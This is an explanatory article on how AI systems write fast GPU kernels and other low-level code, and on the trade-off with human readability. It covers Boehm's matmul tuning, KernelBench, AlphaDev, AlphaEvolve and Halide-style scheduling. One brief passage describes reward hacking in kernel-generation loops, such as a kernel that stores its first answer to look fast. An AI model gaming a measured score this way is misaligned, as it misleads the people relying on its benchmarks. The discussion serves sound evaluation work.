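# Performance and readability in AI-generated low-level code

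## GPU kernels, compilers and how AI systems write fast code

Low-level code is written close to the hardware, in languages such as CUDA, PTX or assembly, where the programmer manages memory and instructions explicitly. Neural networks, cryptography and video depend on it for speed. For most of computing history, specialists wrote it by hand or compilers generated it. Language models now write a growing part of it. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) notes this trend in code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run AI models.

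The fastest low-level code is often hard for people to follow, which matters because reading is one of the ways programmers find mistakes. How the hardware works and how machines generate the code both affect how much readability to ask for, how much it slows the code, and how far tests and proofs can replace a human reader.

### Threads, blocks and memory

A kernel is a function that runs on a GPU. A program on the CPU launches it, and many threads (often millions) execute it, each on its own slice of the data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of its CUDA guide, describes how these threads are arranged. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Several warps make up a thread block, and all the blocks of one launch form a grid. Each thread looks up its position in the block and the grid and uses it to compute which data to handle. This index arithmetic is much of what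 makes a kernel hard to read.

A GPU has tens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors, the units that execute blocks. A block stays on one multiprocessor, so its threads can share memory there and wait for one another. With some exceptions, threads in different blocks can do neither, and a correct kernel has to work whatever order the hardware runs its blocks in.

GPU kernels use three main kinds of memory. Registers are the fastest, and each belongs to a single thread. Shared memory is a small store on the multiprocessor that every thread in a block can access. Global memory is the GPU's main memory. It holds gigabytes and all threads can use it, but it is much slower. In the usual pattern, as Driscoll and colleagues describe it, the threads of a block copy a tile (a small rectangular piece of a matrix) from global into shared memory, do their arithmetic, and write the results back.

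When threads share memory, one thread must not read a value before another has stored it. A barrier, written `__syncthreads()` in CUDA, makes each thread wait until all threads in its block have reached it. Leaving out a necessary barrier creates a data race, in which the result depends on which thread is faster. An unnecessary barrier only wastes time, so anyone tuning a kernel has a reason to remove barriers.

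Recent GPUs also have tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in hardware. The threads of a warp execute each tensor core instruction together, so it also synchronizes them.

### From source code to machine code

NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes how CUDA source is translated in two steps. A compiler first turns it into PTX, the instruction set of a virtual processor. A second program, `ptxas`, then turns the PTX into machine code for a particular GPU. Real instruction sets differ between GPU generations, but PTX hides the differences, so an old program can run on a new chip.

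Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels in Python style, also compiles to PTX, as do Numba and TVM (Vu and Tan, 2026, *RACER*). PTX is the lowest level that NVIDIA publicly documents, which makes it a natural place for checking tools to work.

NVIDIA's example is a kernel that adds two vectors. In CUDA it computes an index, checks that the index is in range, and then does this:

```cuda
c[index] = a[index] + b[index];
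```

The PTX for the whole kernel has 22 instructions, and only one adds two elements of the vectors. The rest fetch parameters, compute addresses, test the range and move data. `ptxas` then optimizes the code again, so the GPU executes a third version of the program.

NVIDIA also offers tile programming, in which the programmer writes operations on whole tiles of data and the compiler distributes the work over threads. This code is shorter and can run on several GPU generations unchanged, but the programmer gives up control over individual threads, which some algorithms and optimizations still need.

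### Why speed makes code harder to follow

Matrix multiplication accounts for almost all the arithmetic in large neural networks. In *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, Boehm (2022) wrote a matrix multiplication kernel in CUDA from scratch, then rewrote it step by step, comparing each version's performance with that of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. The test multiplied 4,092 × 4,092 matrices in 32-bit precision on an A6000 GPU, without using its tensor cores.

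In the first version each thread computes one entry of the result `C`, by multiplying a row of `A` with a column of `B`. With plainer variable names than Boehm's, the core of it is:

```cuda
if (row < M && col < N) {
  float sum = 0;
  for (int k = 0; k < K; k++)
    sum += A[row * K + k] * B[k * N + col];
  C[row * N + col] = alpha * sum + beta * C[row * N + col];
}
```

Anyone who knows the definition of matrix multiplication can check this against it. It runs at 1.3% of the speed of cuBLAS.

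Boehm estimates that the matrix multiplication takes 2·4092³ + 4092² floating-point operations, about 137 billion, which the GPU could do in 4.5 milliseconds at its advertised rate. Moving the required 268 megabytes of data would take another third of a millisecond. But each thread in the first version fetches a full row and a full column for itself, which adds up to 548 gigabytes without caching. Most of the later versions are therefore attempts to fetch less data or to fetch it more efficiently.

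| Version | Main change | Billion operations per second | Share of cuBLAS speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One result per thread | 309 | 1.3% |
| 2 | Neighboring threads read neighboring addresses | 1,987 | 8.5% |
| 3 | Tiles staged in shared memory | 2,980 | 12.8% |
| 4 | A column of results per thread | 8,475 | 36.5% |
| 5 | A square of results per thread | 15,972 | 68.7% |
| 6 | Vectorized loads | 18,237 | 78.4% |
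| 9 | Autotuned tile sizes | 19,721 | 84.8% |
| 10 | A further level of tiling, for warps | 21,779 | 93.7% |

(Versions 7 and 8 were slower, and Boehm left them out. The last version reaches 95% "on a good day".)

Version 2 changes two lines of index arithmetic so that the threads of a warp read consecutive addresses. The hardware then merges their 32 four-byte reads into one 128-byte read, and the kernel runs more than six times as fast. Boehm found no difference in the assembly, because the merging happens while the kernel runs. Even a careful reader of the assembly would miss the reason for the speedup without knowing that the hardware merges reads.

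In version 3, the threads of a block copy one tile of `A` and one of `B` into shared memory and reuse them. One barrier stops threads from multiplying before the tiles are complete, and a second stops fast threads from overwriting tiles that slower ones are still using. Each thread computes 8 results in version 4 and 64 in version 5, so each number it fetches is used in several multiplications. If K is the length of a row of `A`, the reads from shared memory per result fall from 2K in version 3 to 9K/8 in version 4 and K/4 in version 5.

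In version 6, Boehm casts the pointers to a type called `float4` so that one 128-bit instruction moves four numbers. He was puzzled at first that this ran faster than four plain assignments, which do the same thing. His explanation is that the compiler cannot verify that the address is a multiple of 128 bits, and the cast amounts to a promise that it is. Because the cast computes nothing, a reader could mistake it for clutter. The kernel does not check the alignment.

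In the last version, the multiplication and addition sit inside six nested loops, and each thread now computes several small tiles of results. In the lines below, which shorten Boehm's variable names, `p` and `q` pick the tile, `i` and `j` pick an entry in it, and the names in capitals are fixed sizes.

```cuda
acc[(p * TM + i) * (WNITER * TN) + q * TN + j] +=
    a[p * TM + i] * b[q * TN + j];
```

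This performs the same step as the `sum +=` line above, about seventy times faster. To confirm that it multiplies the right elements of `A` and `B`, a reader has to trace each index back through registers and shared memory (where `A` is stored transposed) to global memory. The later kernels also do not handle arbitrary matrix sizes, because Boehm dropped the range check to avoid clutter. He relied on tests that compared the output with cuBLAS on random data for a few sizes.

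Making code faster does not always make it harder to read. In version 4, Boehm arranged the inner loops to need only 72 reads from shared memory. The more obvious arrangement needs 128 as written, but it ran just as fast because the compiler removed the repeated reads.

This kind of work also goes out of date quickly. Boehm spent two weekends getting to about 80% and four more improving on that. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, cudaforfun reports that the same algorithm reaches only 4% of cuBLAS's performance on the newer H100 GPU, while its replacement reaches 107% for matrices of size 4,096. For the Blackwell generation after that, JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* goes from 59.4% to 109.6% of cuBLAS using yet another set of techniques, such as giving different warps different jobs. Vu and Tan describe it as normal for programmers to rewrite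 the same few dozen operators for each GPU generation, number format and serving system. A correct but slow version nearly always exists already, so speed is the only reason to write another, which makes the job a natural one to automate.

### How machines search for fast code

The simplest method is autotuning. A programmer leaves some constants in the code unset, and a script times many combinations of values and keeps the fastest. Boehm's kernel had five such constants, all tile sizes, with about 400 sensible combinations. The best combination improved performance by 5% on his A6000. A different combination was fastest on an A100, where the A6000's best one ran about 6% slower. Boehm could not explain why these combinations were the fastest, and called the method "very unsatisfying". A person still writes the rest of an autotuned kernel, and only the choice of constants is unexplained.

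A superoptimizer goes further and searches over instruction sequences for the fastest one that computes the same function.

A language model can change anything, including the algorithm. On its own it often produces code that fails, so developers put it in a loop with a compiler, a test and a clock. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, tested loops of this sort, and later systems follow much the same outline:

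1. The developer supplies a reference implementation (a simple, slow version that defines the right answer) and the sizes of the inputs, sometimes with facts about the GPU or examples of good kernels.
2. The model writes one or more candidate kernels.
3. The system compiles them and records any error messages.
4. It runs each candidate and the reference on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. This is differential testing. Small differences pass, since reordering arithmetic changes the rounding.
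5. It times the candidates that pass, and may run a profiler to see where the time goes.
6. It gives the model the earlier code together with the errors, test results and timings, and returns to step 2.
7. When the budget runs out, it keeps the fastest candidate that passed.

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GEAK, an AI system that writes GPU kernels, with three rounds of four candidates each. GEAK showed the model the five best kernels so far. KernelAgent ran three workers in parallel for up to five rounds.

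The feedback helps a good deal. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, code written by the model DeepSeek-R1 in one attempt ran faster than PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, on 36% of a set of multi-step problems. With ten rounds of feedback that included both error messages and profiler output, that share rose to 72%. Sampling many independent attempts also helped, but only on problems the model had some chance of solving. DeepSeek-V3 failed on 34 variants of convolution even with 100 attempts at each.

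Wang and colleagues found that GEAK's loop was better at repairing kernels than at speeding them up. Over its rounds, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Part of that fall occurred because the average covers only correct kernels, and the newly repaired ones were slow. The edits are better evidence. Of 352 successive changes, most either altered little or fixed errors, and few were rewrites aimed at speed. Errors are easier to act on because an error message points to a line, while a slow kernel may need a different plan. GEAK ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 in this study, so the finding may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

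One of the failures shows that a short, tidy kernel can still be wrong. The kernel was supposed to average the exponentials of a list of numbers. It filled the unused places at the end of its last block with zeros, a common practice that is harmless in a plain sum, but then it took the exponentials. Since exp(0) is 1, every unused place added 1 to the total.

None of the seven steps tests whether a person can understand the winning kernel. The loop also selects kernels by a measured score, so it can reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure. For example, a kernel that stored its answer on the first run and returned it on later runs would appear extremely fast if the timing code didn't guard against this.

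### KernelBench

Much of the evidence about AI-written kernels comes from KernelBench, a benchmark Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025. It has 250 problems, each with a reference written in PyTorch. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse into one kernel, which means fewer reads and writes to global memory. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, including AlexNet and a small GPT. The AI model receives the reference as a class named `Model` and must return a faster replacement named `ModelNew`. It may choose which operations to rewrite and in which language.

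The correctness test runs both classes on five sets of random inputs of fixed shape. *KernelBench*, a post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, gives the tolerance as 0.01, both absolute and relative. Under PyTorch's usual comparison, an output that should be 1 would pass anywhere between 0.98 and 1.02. The lab calls this threshold generous and chose it to allow lower precision and alternative algorithms. It also chose not to test other shapes because its aim was cheap, specialized kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) notes that later researchers found weaknesses in these tests.

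For speed, the benchmark divides the running time of the PyTorch version by that of the new kernel. A result of 2 means twice as fast. The overall score, written fast_p, combines this with correctness:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

N is the number of problems, and the expression inside the sum is 1 for each problem whose kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline, and 0 otherwise. If a model writes correct kernels for three out of four problems, with speedups of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5, its fast_0 is 75%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%.

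The score depends on the baseline. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time ("eager" mode), but it also has a compiler, `torch.compile`, that can fuse them. On Level 1, DeepSeek-R1 beat eager mode on 12% of problems and the compiler on 38%. The compiler was easier to beat here, even though it is meant to be faster, because its fixed overhead is large relative to the runtime of small kernels.

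A big speedup need not come from obscure code. One Level 1 problem multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and the PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included. Several models noticed that scaling each row is enough. The heart of the kernel is one line:

```cuda
out[row * M + col] = diag[row] * mat[row * M + col];
```

It ran 13 times as fast as the reference and is arguably clearer. Boehm's case is harder because cuBLAS has so little waste to remove.

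### AI-written kernels in late 2026

When KernelBench appeared, the best models beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of its problems in a single attempt, a figure that is now out of date. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. In its original measurements, the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

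Models do less well on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Kernel writing mostly suits models better, since a machine can compare outputs and measure running time. Whether the next engineer will understand the code is closer to a matter of judgment.

A second METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), looked at people working with AI on an optimization task. In the pilot, participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training), and METR randomly assigned each one to one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. This is indirect evidence about kernels, since there are many ways to speed up such a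 script, but it suggests that newer models shorten performance work even when a person is in charge.

Companies are building these loops for their own systems. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), from the data and AI software company Databricks, announced an agentic system that generates and validates specialized kernels for inference, the running of trained models. Driscoll and colleagues list several more efforts, including NVIDIA's use of DeepSeek-R1 and work by the startups Standard Kernel and Mako. Some check their kernels with tests, program analysis or review by another AI agent. As of their August 2026 survey, none of the listed efforts offered a formal guarantee that the fast kernel computes the same function as the slow one.

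## What it means for low-level code to be readable

Without a formal guarantee, engineers have to rely on tests and on reading the code. "Readable" can mean at least four things here:

- A reader can follow the text line by line and say what each instruction does.
- A reader can recognize the algorithm, the method by which the code reaches its result.
- A reviewer can judge whether the code is correct.
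- An engineer can change the code safely, which for low-level code includes not slowing it down.

Code can have some of these properties and lack others. The kernel that averaged exponentials was short and had an obvious purpose, but a reviewer could easily miss that each padded zero added 1 to the total. An expert would soon recognize tiled multiplication in Boehm's last matrix kernel but would need much longer to confirm that the indices are correct. The text of a kernel also gives little idea of its speed. Of the correct kernels that Wang and colleagues tested, 18% ran slower than PyTorch on an A100 GPU and 76% did on an L20.

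### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write short assembly programs by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had it add one instruction at a time and rewarded programs that sorted correctly and were short or fast. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version the researchers knew of. For four numbers, both versions have 28 instructions, and for five, AlphaDev's has 42 and the human version has 46.

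Each instruction is simple: it copies a number, compares two numbers, or copies one if a comparison came out a certain way. It is harder to see why the routine still works with an instruction missing. The human version is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each put two numbers in order. Its first step orders B and C, so that B ≤ C. The remaining steps then fit A in:

| Output | Human version | AlphaDev |
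|---|---|---|
| Smallest | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Middle | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Largest | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

Since B ≤ C, C can never be smaller than both A and B, so AlphaDev's version can ignore it when finding the smallest number. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that this "looks like a mistake". A reviewer who saw only these steps would be right to reject them, because without the guarantee that B ≤ C, they turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3 and lose the 1.

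A reviewer can still verify that the whole routine is correct without understanding it. The routine only compares and moves numbers, so its behavior depends only on their order. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties (Neri, 2023, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*), and a test can try all 13, though few kernels have so few cases.

Neri also found shorter programs. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported that a search through roughly 10³² programs proved 17 instructions to be the minimum for three numbers. Neri wrote one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15 and no branches. (The original claim may still hold for the limited set of instructions AlphaDev could use.)

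The 15-instruction program makes three comparisons, combines the results into an index, and uses it to look up where to store each input in a table of 24 small numbers. Neri put a C++ translation beside nearly every instruction, so the text is easy to follow, but the algorithm is hidden in the table. Six of the table's entries are never used, because two of the eight possible combinations of comparison results are logically impossible.

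A third program by Neri is plain C++ with three steps, each of which puts two numbers in order. It is more readable than AlphaDev's routine. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took 6% to 29% longer to run, depending on the compiler and processor.

### What happened to the routines in C++

Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind also translated the sorting routines from assembly into C++, partly to make them more usable for people, and added them to libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source LLVM compiler project. To sort five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the shortest one because it led to more efficient C++. They measured improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five elements and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. They attribute these gains to both AlphaDev's shortcut and avoiding branches.

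In LLVM's source code, the shortcut is a function named `__partially_sorted_swap`. A comment above it gives the assumption that the second and third elements are already in order. With the names shortened, the routine for three elements is:

```cpp
cond_swap(x2, x3);
partially_sorted_swap(x1, x2, x3);
```

The name and the comment make the method recognizable. They also let a reviewer check the assumption against the line above, and they warn engineers not to swap the two lines.

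*Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* (Ashouri, 2024) later proposed a rewrite of this code that made the compiled routine one instruction shorter. Klauser (2024) asked in reply how the change improved things, and LLVM still uses the older logic.

LLVM's developers later made both functions return a value, which the three-element routine uses to record whether anything moved. In the source as of August 2026, `__partially_sorted_swap` returns the wrong value for elements that are already in order. It returns false only if the third element is smaller than both the first and the second, which the function's own assumption rules out, so it always reports a swap. The elements still end up in the right order, so a test that checked only the order would pass. Clear names and a correct comment did not prevent the mistake, though they make it easy to demonstrate.

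Effects on speed were harder to foresee. According to LLVM's change log, a developer simplified the sorting code in August 2024, and another undid the change in September because it slowed sorting down. The first developer restored it in October because, although it was slower on small inputs, it fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and attention code

AlphaEvolve is a later Google DeepMind system that puts language models in a loop with automated tests, much as the kernel-writing systems do. One of the programs it wrote is a rule that helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule is meant to reduce the waste that occurs when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors.

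Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources and had been in production for over a year. It also counts the code's readability as an operational advantage, because engineers can interpret, debug, predict and deploy it more easily. The announcement includes no figures for a less readable rule, so it does not show whether readability reduced performance.

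AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention by as much as 32.5% by changing low-level GPU instructions. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, a central operation in language models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes what AlphaEvolve edited as intermediate code from XLA, a compiler for neural networks. Google DeepMind says engineers don't usually modify such code because compilers have already optimized it heavily, but it also says the changes help experts find bottlenecks and bring the improvements into their own codebase. People may therefore still need to understand what changed and why it helped, even if they never read the whole program.

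AlphaEvolve proposed rewriting a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, using Verilog, the language chip designers normally use. The rewrite removed unnecessary bits and had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. Google adopted the design even though it was unfamiliar, but the update does not explain how engineers checked it.

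Engineers can also keep the program that generates code readable without making its output readable. For a matrix multiplication kernel used by Google's Gemini models, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the work into tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that a tool called Propeller follows when it arranges the machine code of finished programs. Nobody could read all the machine code that such a rule affects, but a person can review the rule once.

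### What studies of readability measure

Most studies of readability in AI-generated code look at ordinary Python. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) gave 2,735 tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. Of the tasks, 1,000 came from real projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Each task had a human solution written before 2022.

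A statistical model scored all the code for readability. It was built from 61 candidate features, such as naming, comments, line length, symbol variety and text alignment. At best, it agreed with human labels on 77.5% of 360 test snippets. The AI code scored higher than the human code on 57% of the tasks from real projects and 51% of the LeetCode tasks, a small difference overall. When the AI code was less readable, its most common fault was excessive complexity. Human code more often lacked comments.

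The readability score is a poor guide to correctness. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability between solutions that passed their tests and solutions that failed.

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, steered models toward readable code by adjusting the models' internal activity. They measured readability by comment density, the quality of names, and cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program's branches and loops. They acknowledge that these measures leave out other factors and that readers disagree. In their example, three users ask for different improvements to a piece of code, and a fourth is still dissatisfied after all three improvements are made.

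Measures such as counts of names, comments and branches would be of little use for judging a kernel's readability. Neri's table-driven program has a comment on nearly every line and no branches, which gives it the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity, yet its method is obscure. The counts would also barely differ between Boehm's first and second kernels, although changing two lines of index arithmetic made the second much faster. Deleting a necessary barrier could even improve a score by shortening the code.

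Few experiments measure speed and readability together. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on qualities of AI-written code other than correctness. Readability accounted for 12.9% of the coverage and performance for 23.3%, but researchers rarely studied systematically how one quality affects another. In the study's two workshops, industry practitioners were mainly concerned about maintainability and readability.

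They then ran their own experiment, in which three models tried to fix 300 issues in Python projects. For the 17 issues that all three had fixed, they asked each model to rewrite its fix to improve one quality, such as running time or maintainability. They measured maintainability by counting warnings from a code analysis tool. Ten of GPT-4o's fixes still worked after it rewrote them for speed, and all ten ran faster. But the fixes it rewrote for maintainability sped up by about as much. In one case both versions took 14 seconds, down from 39. The request for speed was therefore probably not the cause, and the experiment reveals little about a trade-off between speed and maintainability. The timings also covered a project's whole test run, and a fix of a few lines is a tiny part of that. No comparable experiment seems to exist for GPU kernels.

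### Constraints a developer could impose

A developer who wants readable kernels can ask for specific properties instead of a high score. Some would slow the code down more than others:

| Constraint | What it requires | Must it cost speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Named stages | Separate named functions for loading, computing and storing | No, if they stay in one kernel |
| Documented layouts | A description of where data sits in memory and which thread handles it | No |
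| Size limit | A maximum number of lines or instructions | Sometimes |
| No inline assembly | No hand-written machine instructions inside the source | Sometimes |
| Higher-level language | For example, Triton instead of CUDA | Sometimes |

Asking for readable code in the prompt is not enough. Ye and colleagues found that instructions about style and things to avoid made code more readable than a bare prompt did, but the contents of the prompt explained less than 30% of the variation in readability. A script can reject a kernel that is too long, contains assembly or uses the wrong language, but it is harder to check automatically whether a name or comment is accurate.

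Named functions usually don't slow a program down, because a compiler can copy a small function's body into the place that calls it. LLVM marks `__partially_sorted_swap` as suitable for this. Making each stage a separate kernel, however, would be slower because it would lose the benefit of fusion.

Comments are removed during compilation, so they don't affect speed. Developers can also write an assumption as a check that the program runs. In 2023 LLVM's developers withdrew an optimization of their sorting function from a release because programs that supplied a faulty comparison rule could read memory out of bounds. They then added checks for the assumption behind the optimization. The checks are off by default, and according to LLVM's change log, disabled checks let the compiler rely on the assumption. Boehm's `float4` cast depends on a similar assumption about alignment, which a comment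 or a check could make visible.

A size limit is a crude tool. Mankowitz and colleagues found that shorter programs were reliably faster only when they had no branches, and Neri's table shows that a short program can be obscure. A limit can also rule out separate code for different input sizes, which some fast kernels need. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's search can already use program length and code complexity to keep its candidates varied. A developer could use the same measurements to enforce a limit.

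Neri's C++ program shows that a ban on assembly can be harmless. But AlphaEvolve found the FlashAttention speedup below the level of the source code, so a ban would lose that speedup unless engineers could get the same effect from the source.

A higher-level language can even make AI-generated code faster. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) compared two matrix multiplication kernels by GPT-5. The Triton kernel took 0.11 milliseconds and the CUDA kernel took 0.5. Triton's compiler automatically used the GPU's newest matrix instructions, while GPT-5's CUDA code used older ones, probably because its training data held few examples of the new ones. An expert could have used the new instructions in CUDA too, so the gap reflects GPT-5's knowledge more than any limit of CUDA. CUDA's control may still be useful for more complex kernels, but GPT-5 could not take advantage of it. Even with explicit instructions,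 it failed in all ten attempts to write a correct attention kernel that used the experts' optimizations.

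## Writing the computation and its schedule separately

Boehm's last matrix kernel is hard to read largely because the same code defines the product of two matrices and sets the tile sizes, the memory each tile occupies and the order in which threads do the work. The last three choices make up the schedule, which changes a program's speed but not its result. In Halide, a language for image processing from the early 2010s, programmers write the schedule separately, so the definition of the result can stay short.

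### Halide

A common example, which *HaliVer* (2024) also uses, is a two-step blur. `blur_x` averages each pixel with its left and right neighbors, and `blur_y` then averages the results vertically.

```cpp
blur_x(x, y) = (in(x-1, y) + in(x, y) + in(x+1, y)) / 3;
blur_y(x, y) = (blur_x(x, y-1) + blur_x(x, y) + blur_x(x, y+1)) / 3;
```

Halide programmers call these lines the algorithm. They contain no loops and leave open when to compute `blur_x` and where to keep it. According to the survey *Scheduling Languages* (2024), a schedule decides how much of each intermediate image to compute at a time, how much to store, and in what order to go through the pixels. One possible schedule is a single line:

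```cpp
blur_x.compute_root();
```

This computes all of `blur_x` before starting on `blur_y`. It computes nothing twice, but the intermediate image is as big as the original, so for a large photo the processor may have to write it to main memory and fetch it back. A faster schedule works in tiles:

```cpp
blur_y.tile(x, y, xi, yi, 256, 32).vectorize(xi, 8).parallel(y);
blur_x.compute_at(blur_y, x).vectorize(x, 8);
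```

This schedule cuts the output into tiles 256 pixels wide and 32 high, spreads the rows of tiles over the processor's cores, and handles eight pixels per instruction. For each tile, it computes only the part of `blur_x` that the tile needs. That part has 34 rows, because the vertical average reaches one row above the tile and one below. The program therefore computes 8,704 intermediate values for 8,192 outputs. This is about 6% extra work, but working in tiles lets the intermediate values fit in a fast cache.

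*Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) explains that Halide guarantees a program's output depends on the algorithm and not on the schedule. It can guarantee this because its functions have no side effects and programmers don't write the loops or their bounds. The compiler works out that a tile needs 34 rows. A bad schedule can make the blur very slow, but it can't make the program use a pixel before computing it. As long as the compiler has no bugs, a reviewer who only wants to know what the program computes can read just the two lines of the algorithm.

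The schedule can greatly affect speed. *Interactive Compiler Scheduling by Navigation* (2026) reports that a Gaussian blur of a 1536 × 2560 color image took 278.3 milliseconds with Halide's default schedule and 1.02 milliseconds with an expert's. An automatic scheduler from 2019 produced a schedule somewhat slower than the expert's. A few coordinated changes would have closed the gap, but they were difficult to find in the generated code. So Halide makes it easier to see what a program computes, but helps much less with seeing why it is slow.

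The separation also covers only optimizations that don't change the formula. *A Language for Describing Optimization Strategies* (2020) gives an example of one that does. A filter that takes a weighted sum of a 3 × 3 square of pixels can run faster as a vertical pass and a horizontal pass, but only for certain weights. Halide has no scheduling command for this, so programmers have to rewrite the algorithm. The two-line blur above is already rewritten this way, since the most direct definition would average nine pixels at once.

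FlashAttention depends on a rewrite of the same kind. Attention uses softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row. To avoid overflow, programs first subtract the row's largest score from each score. FlashAttention processes the row in pieces, keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales its earlier results whenever a larger score appears. The result is mathematically the same, but a Halide-style schedule would not produce this method from the textbook formula, so someone has to justify the new formula separately.

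### TVM and Exo

TVM, a compiler for neural networks, took over Halide's separation. Its algorithm for a matrix product fits on one line, where `k` is the index to sum over:

```python
C = te.compute((M, N), lambda i, j: te.sum(A[i, k] * B[k, j], axis=k))
```

Since every schedule is meant to give the same result, a program can search for a fast one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) credits TVM and a later system, Ansor, with advancing this search through learned models that predict a schedule's performance. But such systems have not displaced hand-optimized code in the software that serves large models, according to *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026).

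Exo, a research language, starts from ordinary loops and treats the schedule as a series of small rewrites, such as splitting a loop, swapping two loops or copying a tile into faster memory. The compiler checks each rewrite and rejects any that would change the result. Programmers can print the code after any step to trace a complicated kernel back to the simple one.

Exo also lets programmers describe a chip's special instructions in a library, each with a short program that defines what the instruction does, so they can support a new chip without changing the compiler. But Exo doesn't verify these descriptions, so an error in one could produce a wrong kernel even though every rewrite passed its check.

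### Tile languages

Tile programming, which many of today's GPU kernels use, separates less than Halide does. The source still mixes the computation with its tiling, and at most the thread-level work moves to the compiler. This is the main loop of a matrix multiplication in Triton, without the code for matrices that don't divide evenly into tiles:

```python
for k in range(0, K, BLOCK_K):
    a = tl.load(a_ptrs)
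    b = tl.load(b_ptrs)
    acc = tl.dot(a, b, acc)
    a_ptrs += BLOCK_K * stride_ak
    b_ptrs += BLOCK_K * stride_bk
```

Here `a` and `b` are whole tiles, and `tl.dot` multiplies them and adds the product to `acc`. The loop has no thread numbers, shared memory or barriers because Triton's compiler handles them. The programmer still computes addresses and writes masks, which mark the places in a tile that lie inside the array. The kernel that averaged exponentials incorrectly was written in Triton, and hiding the threads did not prevent its mistake, which was in how it filled the places outside the array.

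Other tile languages divide the work differently:

| Language | Visible in the source | Left to the compiler or library |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | Tile sizes, addresses, masks | Threads, shared memory, barriers |
| cuTile (NVIDIA) | Tile sizes and the position of each tile | The same, plus most address arithmetic |
| TileLang | Tiles, the memory that holds each one, and how loading overlaps with arithmetic | Most thread-level detail, unless the programmer sets it |
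| ThunderKittens | Tile operations in C++, memory placement, synchronization | How a tile is spread over registers and shared memory |
| CuTe (NVIDIA) | Threads, copies, synchronization, data layouts | Index arithmetic that follows from the layouts |

CuTe is the lowest-level of these. Its central idea is the layout, which is a shape and a step size for each dimension. A 4 × 8 matrix with steps (8, 1) stores entry (2, 3) at position 2·8 + 3·1 = 19. With steps (1, 4), the same entry is at 2·1 + 3·4 = 14. A CUDA programmer might explain the layout in a comment, but in CuTe it is part of the program, and the compiler derives the addresses from it. CuTe began as C++ templates and now also has a Python version, CuTe DSL.

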